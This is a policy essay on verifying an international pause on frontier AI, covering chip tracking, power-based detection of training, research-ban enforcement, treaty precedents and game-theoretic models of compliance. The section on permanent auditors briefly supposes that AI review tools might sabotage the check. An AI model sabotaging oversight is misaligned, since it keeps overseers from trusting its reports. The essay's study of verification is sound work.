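Governments could track new advanced AI chips fairly easily because few companies can make them. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced circuits, only three firms make the fast memory the chips use, and TSMC in Taiwan fabricates almost all the advanced processors (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026, *How to Catch a GPU*). Inspectors at these companies could record each new chip and follow it to a registered data centre. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) estimates that governments could set up a registry of chip owners and locations in less than a year. No international registry exists yet, and a country that joined one would have to reveal how much computing power its companies and armed forces have.

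Chips already sold are harder to find. Scher and colleagues would start with the manufacturers' sales records, since even classified government projects probably got their chips through traceable channels. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect governments could trace much of the rest, leaving roughly a million untraced. If those were as powerful as H100s, a cluster with a tenth of them would need about two months to repeat the largest training run Epoch AI knows of. This estimate gives a rough upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster and is not evidence that one exists.

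Smuggling would add to the gap. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025, despite American export controls. US authorities have responded by hiding trackers in some shipments, according to a Reuters report quoted in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025).

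A cheaper method is to verify each chip's location remotely. A trusted server sends the chip a message and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds puts the chip within 1,500 kilometres of the server, and several servers can narrow the location to a region. Jacob Feldgoise and two colleagues at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, compared signal timing with four other kinds of location check. Feldgoise told Tavenner that only signal timing and physical inspection met all their criteria. In more than ten million simulated scenarios, inspections never caught more smuggled chips per dollar than signal timing did.

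The method reveals little about the owner beyond a rough location, but it depends on a secret key inside each chip. Anyone who extracted the key could have another machine answer in the chip's place, and Scher and Thiergart doubted that existing chips could withstand the most capable governments. They estimated that a secure version was two to four years away. Knowing where a chip is also doesn't show how it is being used. *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, published by Tech Policy Press, points out that a chip in Singapore might serve an American company's customers or train a model for an intermediary with ties to China.

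Nvidia has already built location verification software for its chips. The Standard's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling* describes it as an optional update, and Nvidia says customers choose whether to install the monitoring service. A trade association that includes Nvidia has called mandatory tracking "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Congressman Bill Foster, who co-sponsored a bill to require it, said Nvidia's representatives told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm his account. Customers might install such software to catch thieves, but a government that wants to cheat has no reason to, so an agreement would have to make it compulsory and protect it from tampering by the chip's owner.

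### What satellites and power meters can see

A data centre with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that is unusual for a building of its size. Satellites can photograph it without anyone's permission, but they show only the outside. Electricity records can help, but getting them requires the local utility's cooperation, and some factories and cryptocurrency mines draw power just as steadily. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a program for recognising data centres in satellite images that found every one above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four below that size.

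The table combines their findings with the time each cluster would need for a run at MIRI's highest limit and for a run the size of the largest Epoch AI knows of. These times assume that the chips operate at half their theoretical speed.

| H100 chips in one place | What shows from outside | Time for 10^24 FLOP | Time for 5 × 10^26 FLOP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100,000 | Very hard to conceal | Under 3 hours | 58 days |
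| 10,000 | Large water-cooling plant | 28 hours | 1.6 years |
| 1,000 | Coolers like those on hospitals and hotels | 12 days | 16 years |
| 100 | Fits in a 12-metre container | 4 months | 160 years |

Whether training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos, a common objection to a pause, depends on the size of the run. To repeat today's largest run in a reasonable time, a violator would need a site that satellites can usually spot, though Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out that a state could disguise a site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips. A run of 10^24 FLOP takes only four months on hardware that fits in a container, so satellites can't enforce MIRI's limit. A data centre that trains a forbidden model also looks the same from orbit as one that serves a chatbot, a problem that doesn't arise with silos because they have only one purpose.

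Better algorithms make the problem worse every year. If they keep improving threefold a year, then in four years 1,000 chips could match today's largest run in about ten weeks instead of 16 years. Governments would have to keep lowering their limits and looking for smaller sites. A ban on research would slow this progress. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) models cheating under MIRI's agreement and assumes that algorithms would still improve by 50% a year. At that rate, the same improvement would take about eleven years instead of four. This delay depends on governments being able to enforce the research ban.

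Training also doesn't have to happen in one place. Rahman, who works at MIRI, estimates that a run spread over many small sites could exceed every compute limit so far proposed, even if each site were too small to need registering. The largest published run of the kind Rahman models used about a thousandth of the compute of today's largest ordinary run, so the estimate extrapolates a long way. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) warn in *Distributed and Decentralised Training* that such runs are harder to detect and shut down. Mueller, a sceptic discussed in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), argues that governing AI compute would require total control of distributed computing, which is at best unrealistic.

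Frontier training still needs specialised chips, so governments don't have to watch every computer, as they would for Mueller's conclusion to follow. Splitting the training across sites also wastes some computing power, so a cheat needs more chips in total. Governments that keep a registry of chips can notice that some are missing even when nobody can find the buildings that house them. Rahman thinks that registries, backed by whistleblowers, short-notice inspections and ordinary intelligence work, could close the gap in verification. Scher and Thiergart reached a similar view in 2024, when they advised governments to track chips rather than hunt for secret data centres.

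### Inspecting declared sites

Inspectors can check a chip registry by visiting each declared data centre, counting the chips, and comparing a random sample of serial numbers with the registry. The sample can be small. If an owner has secretly removed 1% of the chips, an inspector who looks for 300 chips picked at random from the registry has a 95% chance of finding at least one missing. Cameras and guarded exits would show whether chips left between visits. Scher and Thiergart thought most of this was feasible within a year or two. These measures would reveal a site's hardware and layout but none of its code.

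Inspections work better when owners don't expect them. The Chip Security Act, which Foster co-sponsored, would accept "periodic" inspections as one way for exporters to comply. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that owners who know when inspectors are coming can move incriminating equipment first.

Inspectors who visit only declared sites will never find an undeclared one, so an agreement also needs challenge inspections, in which a member can demand access to any suspicious place at short notice. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives its members this right and does not allow anyone to refuse, but no member has ever used it.

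### What known chips are doing

Switching off a cluster is the surest way to show that it isn't training anything. But MIRI's draft would let people keep using existing models, so most large data centres would stay on. Verifiers would then have to distinguish training from inference (running a finished model to answer users).

One proposal is to account for all the time the chips spend working. The operator logs every job, and verifiers repeat a random sample on computers that both sides trust. If the results match and the logged hours add up to the total available, the chips had no time for a secret run. The lower the limit on training compute, the more precise this accounting must be. A data centre with 100,000 H100s has 72 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. A forbidden run of 10^24 FLOP takes about 280,000 chip-hours, so the operator could hide it in 0.4% of the month's total. A run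 the size of today's largest would be much harder to hide because it would take about 140 million chip-hours, or nearly two months of the whole site's capacity.

Verifiers could also limit the connections between chips. Scher and Thiergart suggest grouping chips into pods of, for example, 128, with fast connections inside each pod and very slow ones outside. Text answers could still get out, but the pods couldn't exchange enough data to train a model together efficiently. This needs no access to code, and verifiers could use mostly existing equipment. But new training methods that exchange less data could undermine it, and it would interfere with permitted uses such as video. It also suits a high limit on training compute much better than a low one, because a single pod of 128 H100s could finish a run of 10^24 FLOP in about three months with no outside connection.

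Verifiers could also monitor the power that chips draw. Training and inference use power in different patterns, partly because a training run regularly stops to update the model's weights. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) tested a detector based on this difference on a single Nvidia H200, using 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 other kinds of work. The detector separated training from everything else with 97% accuracy on models absent from its training data. When the experimenters tried four ways of disguising training as inference, it detected three of them at least 99% of the time.

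Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, trained a detector only on permitted work, so that anything else would raise an alarm, including new kinds of cheating that a detector trained on known cheating might miss. In 23.4 hours of recordings from one chip, the detector caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among permitted work, typically within three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

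This is a strong result for a first prototype, but a data centre is a much harder setting. At the same rate, 100,000 chips would produce more than 11,000 false alarms an hour. Verifiers could ignore isolated alarms, since a large run keeps many chips busy at once, but nobody has shown how well this works. Kimpson also used a very small model and did not test the detector against an operator who adjusted the disguise to evade it.

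The recording of permitted work is another weak point. If it leaves out some permitted work, the detector raises constant alarms, and the verifier knows that something is wrong. But if the operator secretly trains a model while the verifier is making the recording, the detector can learn to treat training as permitted and raise no alarm. The verifier can test for this by running some training and seeing whether the alarm goes off. Kimpson found that this test exposes some bad recordings but not all.

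Other researchers are studying how much a power meter can reveal about a larger site. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) looks for training in the power draw of a whole data centre, though so far only in simulated data. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) calculates how much hidden computing a given power reading would allow, whatever the kind of work. That would suit a limit set in FLOP, but it is an open question how tight the bound can be in practice.

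The most ambitious proposal puts a small, secure processor next to each AI chip, inside a case that destroys the chip if anyone opens it. The processor could log what the chip does, or stop it from working with too many other chips. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart estimated that engineers could design and test one version in under two years and would need another year to mass-produce and install it. Each government would also have to make sure that the other had not built in a backdoor, which may take longer than the engineering.

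These methods differ a great deal in what the inspected party gives away:

| Method | What verifiers would learn | State in late 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Switching chips off | That the chips are idle | Available |
| Logs and repeated jobs | Code and model weights, unless the shared site keeps them sealed | Proposed; needs a data centre both sides trust |
| Limits on connections | Network layout | Proposed; mostly existing equipment |
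| Power measurements | Power use, plus temporary access for the first recording | Prototype on single chips |
| Secure processor beside each chip | Whatever the parties program it to report | Proposed; early designs |

If a pause began tomorrow, governments would have to either switch large clusters off or tolerate much uncertainty about what the clusters were doing. Physical access can often make up for missing technology, as Scher and Thiergart note, but governments are least willing to give access because model weights and code may be among their most closely guarded secrets.

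### Research

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 ways to check or support a ban on research. AI research needs only people and a few chips, whereas secret weapons programmes have usually needed reactors, factories or test ranges. Scher cites an estimate that about half the innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, came from experiments on the equivalent of fewer than eight H100 chips. Scher knows of no reliable way to find every cluster that small.

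Researchers eventually need larger clusters, because many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones. Large clusters would be monitored, so inspectors could review the code of any training there and ask where an unfamiliar method came from. Code review would expose trade secrets, though an automated reviewer could partly protect them by reporting only suspected violations. Code review would also miss any method that a cheat both developed and used on secret chips.

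The number of people to watch is also fairly small. Scher estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of researchers matter for frontier AI. If the research became a crime, he expects total effort to fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, though he calls this speculative.

Whistleblowers are probably the best defence against a secret project. Relying on them requires no new technology and reveals little about people who are following the rules. Scher suggests the US Securities and Exchange Commission as a model. It pays informants 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Governments could also offer asylum to informants and their families. If a project employs 1,000 people and each independently has a one in a thousand chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance that at least one does is 63%. With 50 people, it is 5%. Whistleblowers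 are therefore much more likely to expose a large project than a small and loyal team, which could stay secret for years.

Inspectors can interview researchers and officials and look for inconsistencies between their accounts. The Chemical Weapons Convention already lets inspectors question staff. Someone from the researcher's own country could sit in to prevent abuse, but that might discourage the researcher from talking. Lie detectors would add little at present because scientists have not established that they work reliably, although the CIA and the National Security Agency require them for staff.

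Known AI companies could host permanent auditors. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978, and some AI companies have begun to let outside evaluators work inside them. Auditors could read research plans, experiment logs and code, with AI tools doing most of the reading. This would expose a company's most valuable ideas, and the AI tools would have to be hard to fool and reliable enough not to sabotage the check. A cheaper alternative is to have several employees from different divisions sign a statement that the company is doing no forbidden research. Scher expects such statements to fail against a highly competent cheat.

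Governments could also track where key staff work and whether several of them disappear from public life at once. Scher and Thiergart thought this was feasible within a year. Tracking could reveal a national project that had recruited well-known experts, but it would miss people who trained in secret. It is also among the most intrusive methods, since it follows individuals who may have done nothing wrong. Scher warns that a government could use such powers for political repression.

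All these methods work less well as AI takes over research. An AI agent has no family to bring to safety and no career to protect, and anyone violating the pause can copy it. Once agents can do the work without human experts, a secret project needs only chips and a capable model. Companies can monitor what AI agents write more closely than would be acceptable with employees, and many already scan their models' work for forbidden uses. But such scanning covers only known chips. Scher considers unknown data centres the hardest problem in checking a research ban, so this part of verification depends on how well governments have counted the chips.

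### The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972

The Biological Weapons Convention banned a whole class of weapons but provided no inspectors. A member that suspected another of cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The Soviet Union, one of the treaty's three custodians along with the United States and Britain, nevertheless expanded its weapons programme. It hid much of the work behind Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation that employed tens of thousands of people.

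In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed tainted meat. American intelligence suspected a leak, but some outside scientists, including the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, found the Soviet account plausible. In 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain and described the Soviet biological weapons programme from the inside. The cause of the outbreak stayed in dispute until 1992, when Meselson and others were able to investigate in the city and found that the victims had been downwind of the laboratory. Boris Yeltsin admitted to the programme the same year.

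Much of this applies to AI research. Permitted and forbidden AI research use much the same equipment and skills, as do vaccine and weapons laboratories. Evidence gathered from a distance was suggestive, but people could argue about it for years. The consensus rule in MIRI's draft also resembles the Security Council veto, because it would let an accused state help decide whether anyone may investigate. The case is also a reason for caution about relying on whistleblowers. Tens of thousands of people worked for Biopreparat, yet about fifteen years passed before a senior insider reached the West. In a closed state, the chance that any one person will inform may be far below one in a thousand a year.

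Even poor access helped, however. In January 1991 American and British experts toured four Biopreparat sites. Their hosts had cleaned up beforehand and evaded questions, but the visitors still left convinced that the programme was offensive. The convention's members later spent years negotiating an inspection system. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would put commercial and defence secrets at risk. AI companies and governments would probably raise the same two objections.

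The important difference between an AI agreement and the Biological Weapons Convention is that inspectors could watch the chip supply chain, including companies such as TSMC and ASML, at least for as long as frontier AI needs specialised hardware. The convention had no equivalent companies to watch, because biologists can grow a pathogen from a tiny sample in equipment that many industries use.

### The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987

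The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1987 to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Each side declared how many it had and where, and the other sent inspectors to check the lists. Inspectors then watched the two sides destroy 2,692 missiles by 1991. They could also visit declared sites at short notice, up to 20 times a year at first.

Each side also stationed inspectors outside one of the other's missile factories for up to 13 years. The Soviet factory, at Votkinsk, had made the banned SS-20 and was still making the permitted SS-25, part of which looked very similar to part of the SS-20. American inspectors measured what left the factory and could use an X-ray machine to look inside some missile canisters. They did not need free access to the inside.

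An AI agreement could copy much of this for chips, including the declarations, the short-notice visits and the guards at the factory gate. Votkinsk is also a good precedent for telling training from inference, because the two sides agreed on a narrow measurement that could distinguish a banned SS-20 from a permitted missile without revealing much else. Researchers hope to do the same with power sensors. But a missile's type was fixed, whereas the same chip can run a chatbot in the morning and train a model in the afternoon. Inspectors would therefore have to monitor a data centre continuously, rather than checking once as they did with each missile leaving Votkinsk.

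Destroying the missiles also made cheating harder, because any later sighting of one proved a violation. Under MIRI's draft, millions of chips would stay in use, so finding one would not by itself prove a violation. The treaty also left both countries with thousands of other nuclear weapons, so a few hidden missiles would have changed little. A single hidden training run might matter far more, and once it was over, the violator could copy the model onto ordinary storage drives and send it anywhere.

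Secrecy limited even this treaty. The United States had originally asked for the right to inspect any site at any time. When the Soviet Union became willing to accept, American officials had second thoughts about letting Soviet inspectors into sensitive American sites, and the final treaty covered only declared ones. The inspections ended in 2001. In 2014 the United States, relying on its own intelligence, accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile. Russia denied it, and the United States left the treaty in 2019. Continued inspections might not have prevented the breach, since inspectors had no right to visit undeclared sites. But a pause on superintelligence that might last decades would need inspections with no fixed end date, as well as intelligence agencies that keep monitoring sites that inspectors may not visit.

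## Whether rivals would keep to a pause

Inspections help only if the parties would rather keep a pause than break it. Many critics doubt that any self-interested government would, because they think it would gain more by continuing development, whatever its rival does.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that being months behind could mean being behind for good, so the temptation to break any treaty would be too great. The commentator Hunter Ash argues that nuclear deterrence doesn't apply to superintelligence, because a country that builds a bomb without using it leaves its rival able to retaliate, while a country that builds a superintelligence and keeps control of it has already won. The essay *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* quotes both and disputes their reasoning.

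*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) sets out the payoffs behind the critics' view before arguing against it. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI at least as good as the most competent humans at every kind of cognitive work.) The first number in each cell is country A's payoff and the second is country B's. The numbers show only how each country ranks the outcomes.

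| | B pauses | B races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A pauses | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

If B pauses, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by pausing. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 0 by pausing. So A races either way. B reasons the same way, and both end up with 2 when they could have had 3 by both pausing. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) gives a reason for this ranking of the outcomes. It measures a country's security as its own AI capability minus some multiple of its rival's, so a country that pauses alone loses security every month. But the formula has no term for a catastrophe that hits both countries, so racing was almost bound to come out as the best choice.

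### When a catastrophe hits both sides

Suppose one country builds superintelligence while the other pauses. With probability q, it loses control and everyone loses D. Otherwise, it gains W. If both countries pause, both get 0. Racing against a paused rival is then better than pausing only if (1 − q)W is greater than qD, or equivalently, if q is below W/(W + D).

Ash thinks a pause makes sense only if the chance of catastrophe is well above 50%. By this formula, that is roughly right only if a catastrophe would be no worse than victory would be good. If a catastrophe would be nine times as bad as victory would be good, the threshold is 10%, and if it would be 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1%.

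Above the crossover, each country prefers to pause if the other does, but still prefers to race if the other races, because pausing alone would leave it exposed to the same catastrophe with no chance of winning. Both pausing and both racing are therefore stable outcomes, and as Carlsmith argued, each side's choice depends on what it expects the other to do. Katzke and Futerman (2024) call this a trust dilemma. They argue that the usual reasons for racing, that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and that states put survival first, also imply that a race would be extremely dangerous.

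Whether rivals would keep to a pause also depends on how much more coming first is worth than coming second. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) find that mutual caution becomes stable once the shared loss from hurrying exceeds (0.5 − x)(A − B), where A is the value of coming first, B is the value of coming second, and x is a cautious country's chance of beating one that hurries. If first place is worth 10, second place is worth 2, and x is 30%, the shared loss has to exceed 1.6. Raising the value of second place, for example through a credible promise to share the benefits, lowers this threshold.

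Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, treat a pause as a slower and safer route to superintelligence, so a country that pauses can still win later. They assume that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. Under their formulas, a mutual pause between two equal rivals in a winner-takes-all contest is stable if losing control is at least 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. Above about 8.9 times, each country would pause even if the other raced. Between those figures, each country would pause only if it trusted the other to pause. The simpler formula above would require a ratio of 5.7 at the same risk, mainly because it assumes that a country that pauses cannot win later.

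When one country leads, the country behind has more reason to break a pause. If the leader would win 90% of the time when both pause, it has no reason to race while the follower pauses. The follower would keep to the pause only if it thought losing control was at least 3.7 times as bad as winning is good. Roussel and colleagues consider a pause most dangerous when the two countries are nearly equal, because both then have reason to race.

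These calculations depend on the danger that leaders perceive. Roussel and colleagues, two of whom work at the Future of Life Institute, argue that this perception is growing, and cite petitions, polls and the government safety institutes founded since 2023. These are decent evidence of how scientists and the public see the danger, but weaker evidence of how a president would weigh it against losing to a rival.

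Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lower two payoffs in their table. The payoff for a mutual race falls from 2 to 1 because of the added danger, and the payoff for racing alone falls from 4 to 3 because a rival could steal the winner's model, sabotage its data centres or stay close behind. They conclude that racing no longer dominates. This is strictly correct, but in the revised table racing is still as good as pausing if the rival pauses, and better if the rival races. Their case needs one more small reduction, which they could justify by their own remark that extinction may be much worse than domination by a rival.

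### Detecting a cheat in time

Detection can make a pause hold even in a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose a country advances in secret and its rival resumes racing on finding out. Under the payoffs in the first table, the cheating country gets 2 if its rival finds out in time, and 4 if the rival never finds out or does so only after the cheating country has won. Keeping the agreement would give it 3, so cheating has no advantage once the chance of timely detection reaches 50%.

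*Why I Think Pause is Impossible* objects that rivals usually cooperate because they expect to keep dealing with each other, whereas the first country to control superintelligence might no longer have to deal with the others. Forbidden research can also look just like safety research until it succeeds. The essay then compares the worst regret a country could have from pausing or cheating. If it pauses, it might end up under a rival's permanent control, while if it cheats, it risks only sanctions or a military strike.

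A commenter replied that whoever cheats on a pause also loses if nobody can control the AI. This seems to me a serious problem for the comparison, since the worst result of cheating would then be extinction rather than a finite penalty. The essay's author answered that outsiders still couldn't tell whether a rival was using its chips for alignment or for a breakout, and that a pause would leave the most reckless developers in the lead. Those objections are still valid, but they concern verification and don't show that pausing is irrational.

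Abraham and colleagues also model a repeated contest that ends when AGI arrives, which could happen in any round. Cooperation lasts most easily when AGI is unlikely to arrive in the next round and both sides gain more from cautious development than from racing in the meantime. As AGI gets closer, each side has less future cooperation to lose by cheating, so the threat to resume racing becomes a weaker deterrent.

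### Gan's leader and follower

In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), the economist Li Gan models how much time a country would have to respond. Gan imagines a leader and a follower six months behind. The leader has just built AI that can automate machine learning engineering and, at full speed, would need another 18 months to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field.

The follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, Gan's term for the spread of know-how from the leader. The follower's speed is a + δG, where a is the speed of its own research, G is the capability gap and δ is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month. Gan sets δ at 10.6%, which makes diffusion 81% of the follower's progress at the start.

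If the leader stops, the follower has less to learn from it as the gap closes, and eventually has to rely on its own slow research. If that research proceeds at a constant rate *a*, catching up takes ln(1 + δG/*a*)/δ months, where G is the initial gap and δ is the share of the remaining gap that the follower closes each month by learning from the leader. In Gan's full model, where research speeds up as AI improves, the follower takes 12 months to close the six-month lead.

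The leader could therefore pause alone for about a year without losing first place. In Gan's scenario this lowers the chance of a global catastrophe from 80% to 29%. A mutual pause could last longer, and 24 months would lower the chance to 7%. But these figures assume that the first country to finish also ends the danger from the other's AI. If the follower's AI stays dangerous until its own development is complete, a 24-month mutual pause leaves the chance at 79%.

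### The condition for cooperation

Gan then asks whether both countries would join a pause voluntarily and keep to it. The payoffs, before either side pays for monitoring, again form a prisoner's dilemma:

| | Follower pauses | Follower advances |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Leader pauses | 2.5, 2.5 | 0.6, 3.2 |
| Leader advances | 3.2, 0.6 | 1.0, 1.0 |

Gan values survival at 1 and strategic control at 4, which the two countries share equally unless one advances while the other pauses. The assumed chance of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. Each country also loses 0.8 by advancing or 0.2 by pausing. A mutual pause is therefore worth 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5 to each country.

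The leader proposes a level of monitoring, and the follower accepts or refuses. If it refuses, they race and each gets a payoff of 1.0. If it accepts, both pay for the monitoring in advance, and then each decides whether to advance in secret. The monitoring may expose a cheating country before that country catches up. The other country can then resume development and get 1.0, or keep waiting and get 0.6. Resuming has the higher payoff, so the threat to resume is credible.

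For rivals to keep to a pause, monitoring must be good enough to deter cheating, and its burden on each country must not exceed what that country gains by cooperating. A country that cheats gets a payoff of 3.2 if it isn't detected in time and 1.0 if it is, compared with 2.5 for complying. A 32% chance of timely detection is therefore enough to make cheating no better than complying, on average. If monitoring exposes a cheat at an average rate of m times a month, and the other country has w months to respond, the chance of timely detection is 1 − e^(−mw), which reaches 32% when mw is about 0.383.

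Each country gains 1.5 by cooperating rather than racing, but monitoring at level m reduces that gain by 27m, so neither will accept m above 0.056. Deterring cheating requires mw to be at least 0.383, where w is the time available to respond, in months. At the highest acceptable m, the countries therefore need at least 6.9 months. With less time, they could still deter cheating by monitoring more, but they would be worse off than if they raced.

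A 32% chance of detection also means that 68% of attempted breakouts would succeed. In this model, deterrence works on a government that weighs average outcomes, but does little to stop one that decides to gamble.

### Why the time to respond shrinks

In Gan's model, the pause stops capability research but not the installation of new chips. Total compute doubles every six months, which doubles the speed of research every year. A secret programme that begins later in the pause starts from the same capability as an earlier one but advances faster, so the leader has less time to respond even though its visible lead hasn't changed.

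| Month of the pause | Time the follower needs to catch up | Each country's payoff after paying for monitoring |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 12.0 months | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 months | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 0.70 |

The payoff from a race is 1.0, so the agreement is no longer worth having once its payoff falls below 1.0. This happens after month 18.9, when the follower's catch-up time falls to 6.9 months.

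Matched safety research would extend the date to month 25.5. Both countries would commit to the leader's level of safety research and verify it along with the pause. Gan estimates that this would cut the remaining risk of a 36-month mutual pause by about a third. Because a safer pause is worth more, the countries would pay for more monitoring and have less reason to cheat. The extension would disappear if checking the safety research raised monitoring costs by 27% or more.

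Halving the cost of monitoring extends the date to month 31.8. This figure assumes no matched safety research, so it doesn't combine the two improvements Gan lists. The planned pause lasts 36 months, and at month 31.8 the follower would need the remaining 4.2 months to catch up. After that, a secret programme could not overtake the leader before the scheduled restart, so the date marks where the game stops applying, not where cooperation fails. Making both improvements would therefore give the same final date.

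### What the dates depend on

Gan offers the numbers as an illustration and not as a forecast of how long a treaty would last. The dates move a great deal when one assumption changes:

| Change to the main example | Last month in which cooperation holds |
| --- | --- |
| None | 18.9 |
| Resuming development takes one month | 14.8 |
| Resuming development takes two months | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
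| The leader would get 55% of control in a race | 10.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader | Never |

The main example assumes that a country can resume development instantly, which no company with idle staff and reassigned chips could do. It also gives the follower a fixed 12 months to respond if the leader cheats. If that window shrinks as compute grows, the date can fall to month 12.4. The example treats every alarm as true and public, whereas real monitors would raise false alarms and governments would argue about them. Its cost of monitoring leaves out the secrets each side would have to reveal.

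Gan's values for survival and control are not based on evidence. Gan also treats being overtaken as decisive in itself. If the follower cheats from the first day and the leader waits the full 36 months, the follower overtakes, but the leader still finishes first, in month 39.6, because its research is much faster. This breakout would fail if only finishing first mattered.

A greater danger from AI gives both countries more reason to want a pause, but it can also make the pause harder to enforce, an effect the simpler games leave out. The payoffs above assume that a race has a 40% chance of ending in catastrophe. If Gan uses the scenario's own figure of 80%, a leader that catches its rival cheating would rather keep waiting than join the race, so its threat to resume isn't credible. The threat becomes credible after 6.1 months of safety research, but cooperation then holds only until month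 10.4.

The direction of the result is more reliable than the dates. As long as compute keeps growing during a pause, a fixed standard of monitoring becomes less adequate every month. The AI Futures Project's plan, which Gan uses as a test case, calls for a five-year pause, which would extend far beyond any date in the example. A cap on chip production, which MIRI's draft allows, would slow this decline and might help a long pause more than better detectors would.

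### A coalition without every country

Gan's game has two players, but other countries could also try to build superintelligence, and Roussel and colleagues expect a pause to be harder to sustain with more competitors. MIRI argues that a coalition could still sustain a pause without every country if it controlled advanced chips, the factories that make them and access to cloud computing. The coalition would need to include the United States, China and suppliers such as Taiwan and the Netherlands. Countries outside it could keep the chips they had, but these would wear out or become obsolete and would be very hard to replace.

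Coalition members would get supervised computing power for beneficial uses, and richer members would help poorer ones pay for compliance. Members would refuse to sell chips to outsiders and would ban imports of outsiders' AI services. The research ban would still apply to members' citizens and companies working abroad. The coalition would also pay former AI developers to do safer research, which would make them more expensive for outsiders to hire.

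Gan's account of diffusion gives this plan some support, because a country that relies on know-how from the leaders would slow down once it had caught up with a paused frontier. But the plan would not settle the contest between the United States and China, the two countries that would hold most of the chips. If either broke the pause, denying chips to everyone else would not help.

MIRI acknowledges several other weaknesses. A few leading researchers could move to a country outside the coalition, or a member could secretly place research there. Small countries might not join because they find monitoring too expensive. A country that believed it was close to superintelligence might rush to finish, and members that doubted they could stop it might abandon the pause and race.

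Better algorithms are probably the most serious threat over a long pause. MIRI expects a country with few chips to need many years of research to overcome the coalition's advantage. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think threats of sabotage could delay AI but probably not stop it permanently, because developers will eventually be able to go beyond today's frontier without large data centres. An article in Persuasion warns that this could make monitoring impossible within a few years. MIRI itself says the agreement becomes harder to enforce the longer governments wait to start it.

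MIRI cites North Korea as a precedent for punishing a country that defies the rules. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty, suffered severe sanctions and still built nuclear weapons. The world has survived that failure, but MIRI believes it could not survive a similar one with superintelligence.

MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) argues that wartime alliances, such as the one between the Western powers and the Soviet Union against Germany, are a better comparison. It accepts that some actors would race despite any threat of punishment, so the coalition would have to make it impossible for them to succeed. It also accepts that such alliances last only as long as the threat, and that the threat from superintelligence may not look clear. The wartime allies could see the German army, whereas members of an AI coalition might have to keep up an expensive pause for decades against something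 nobody had built. A successful pause would also make the danger less visible.

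## Anthropic's plan to slow development in steps

Anthropic's plan starts with measures that one company can take alone, whereas MIRI's coalition would achieve little until the United States and China had both joined. The plan then adds rules for all frontier companies in democracies, and ends with an agreement that includes authoritarian states. It does not include a pause. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He fears that authoritarian states would build advanced AI first, expects great benefits from it, and believes that developers can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise.

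### From the June report to the three steps

Anthropic sounded more open to a pause in June. *When AI builds itself*, written for the company by Marina Favaro and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, argued largely from trends. The length of task that AI can reliably complete had been doubling about every four months, down from seven. Anthropic said Claude Opus 4.6 could complete 12-hour tasks in early 2026, so three more doublings would bring that length to 96 hours, more than two working weeks, by early 2027. As PYMNTS's *Anthropic Wants a Global AI Pause If Everyone Else Does* pointed out, the company did not promise to stop unless its rivals verifiably did so too.

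Six days later, Amodei asked for mandatory testing, which didn't depend on rivals agreeing. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), he wanted the tests to cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research.

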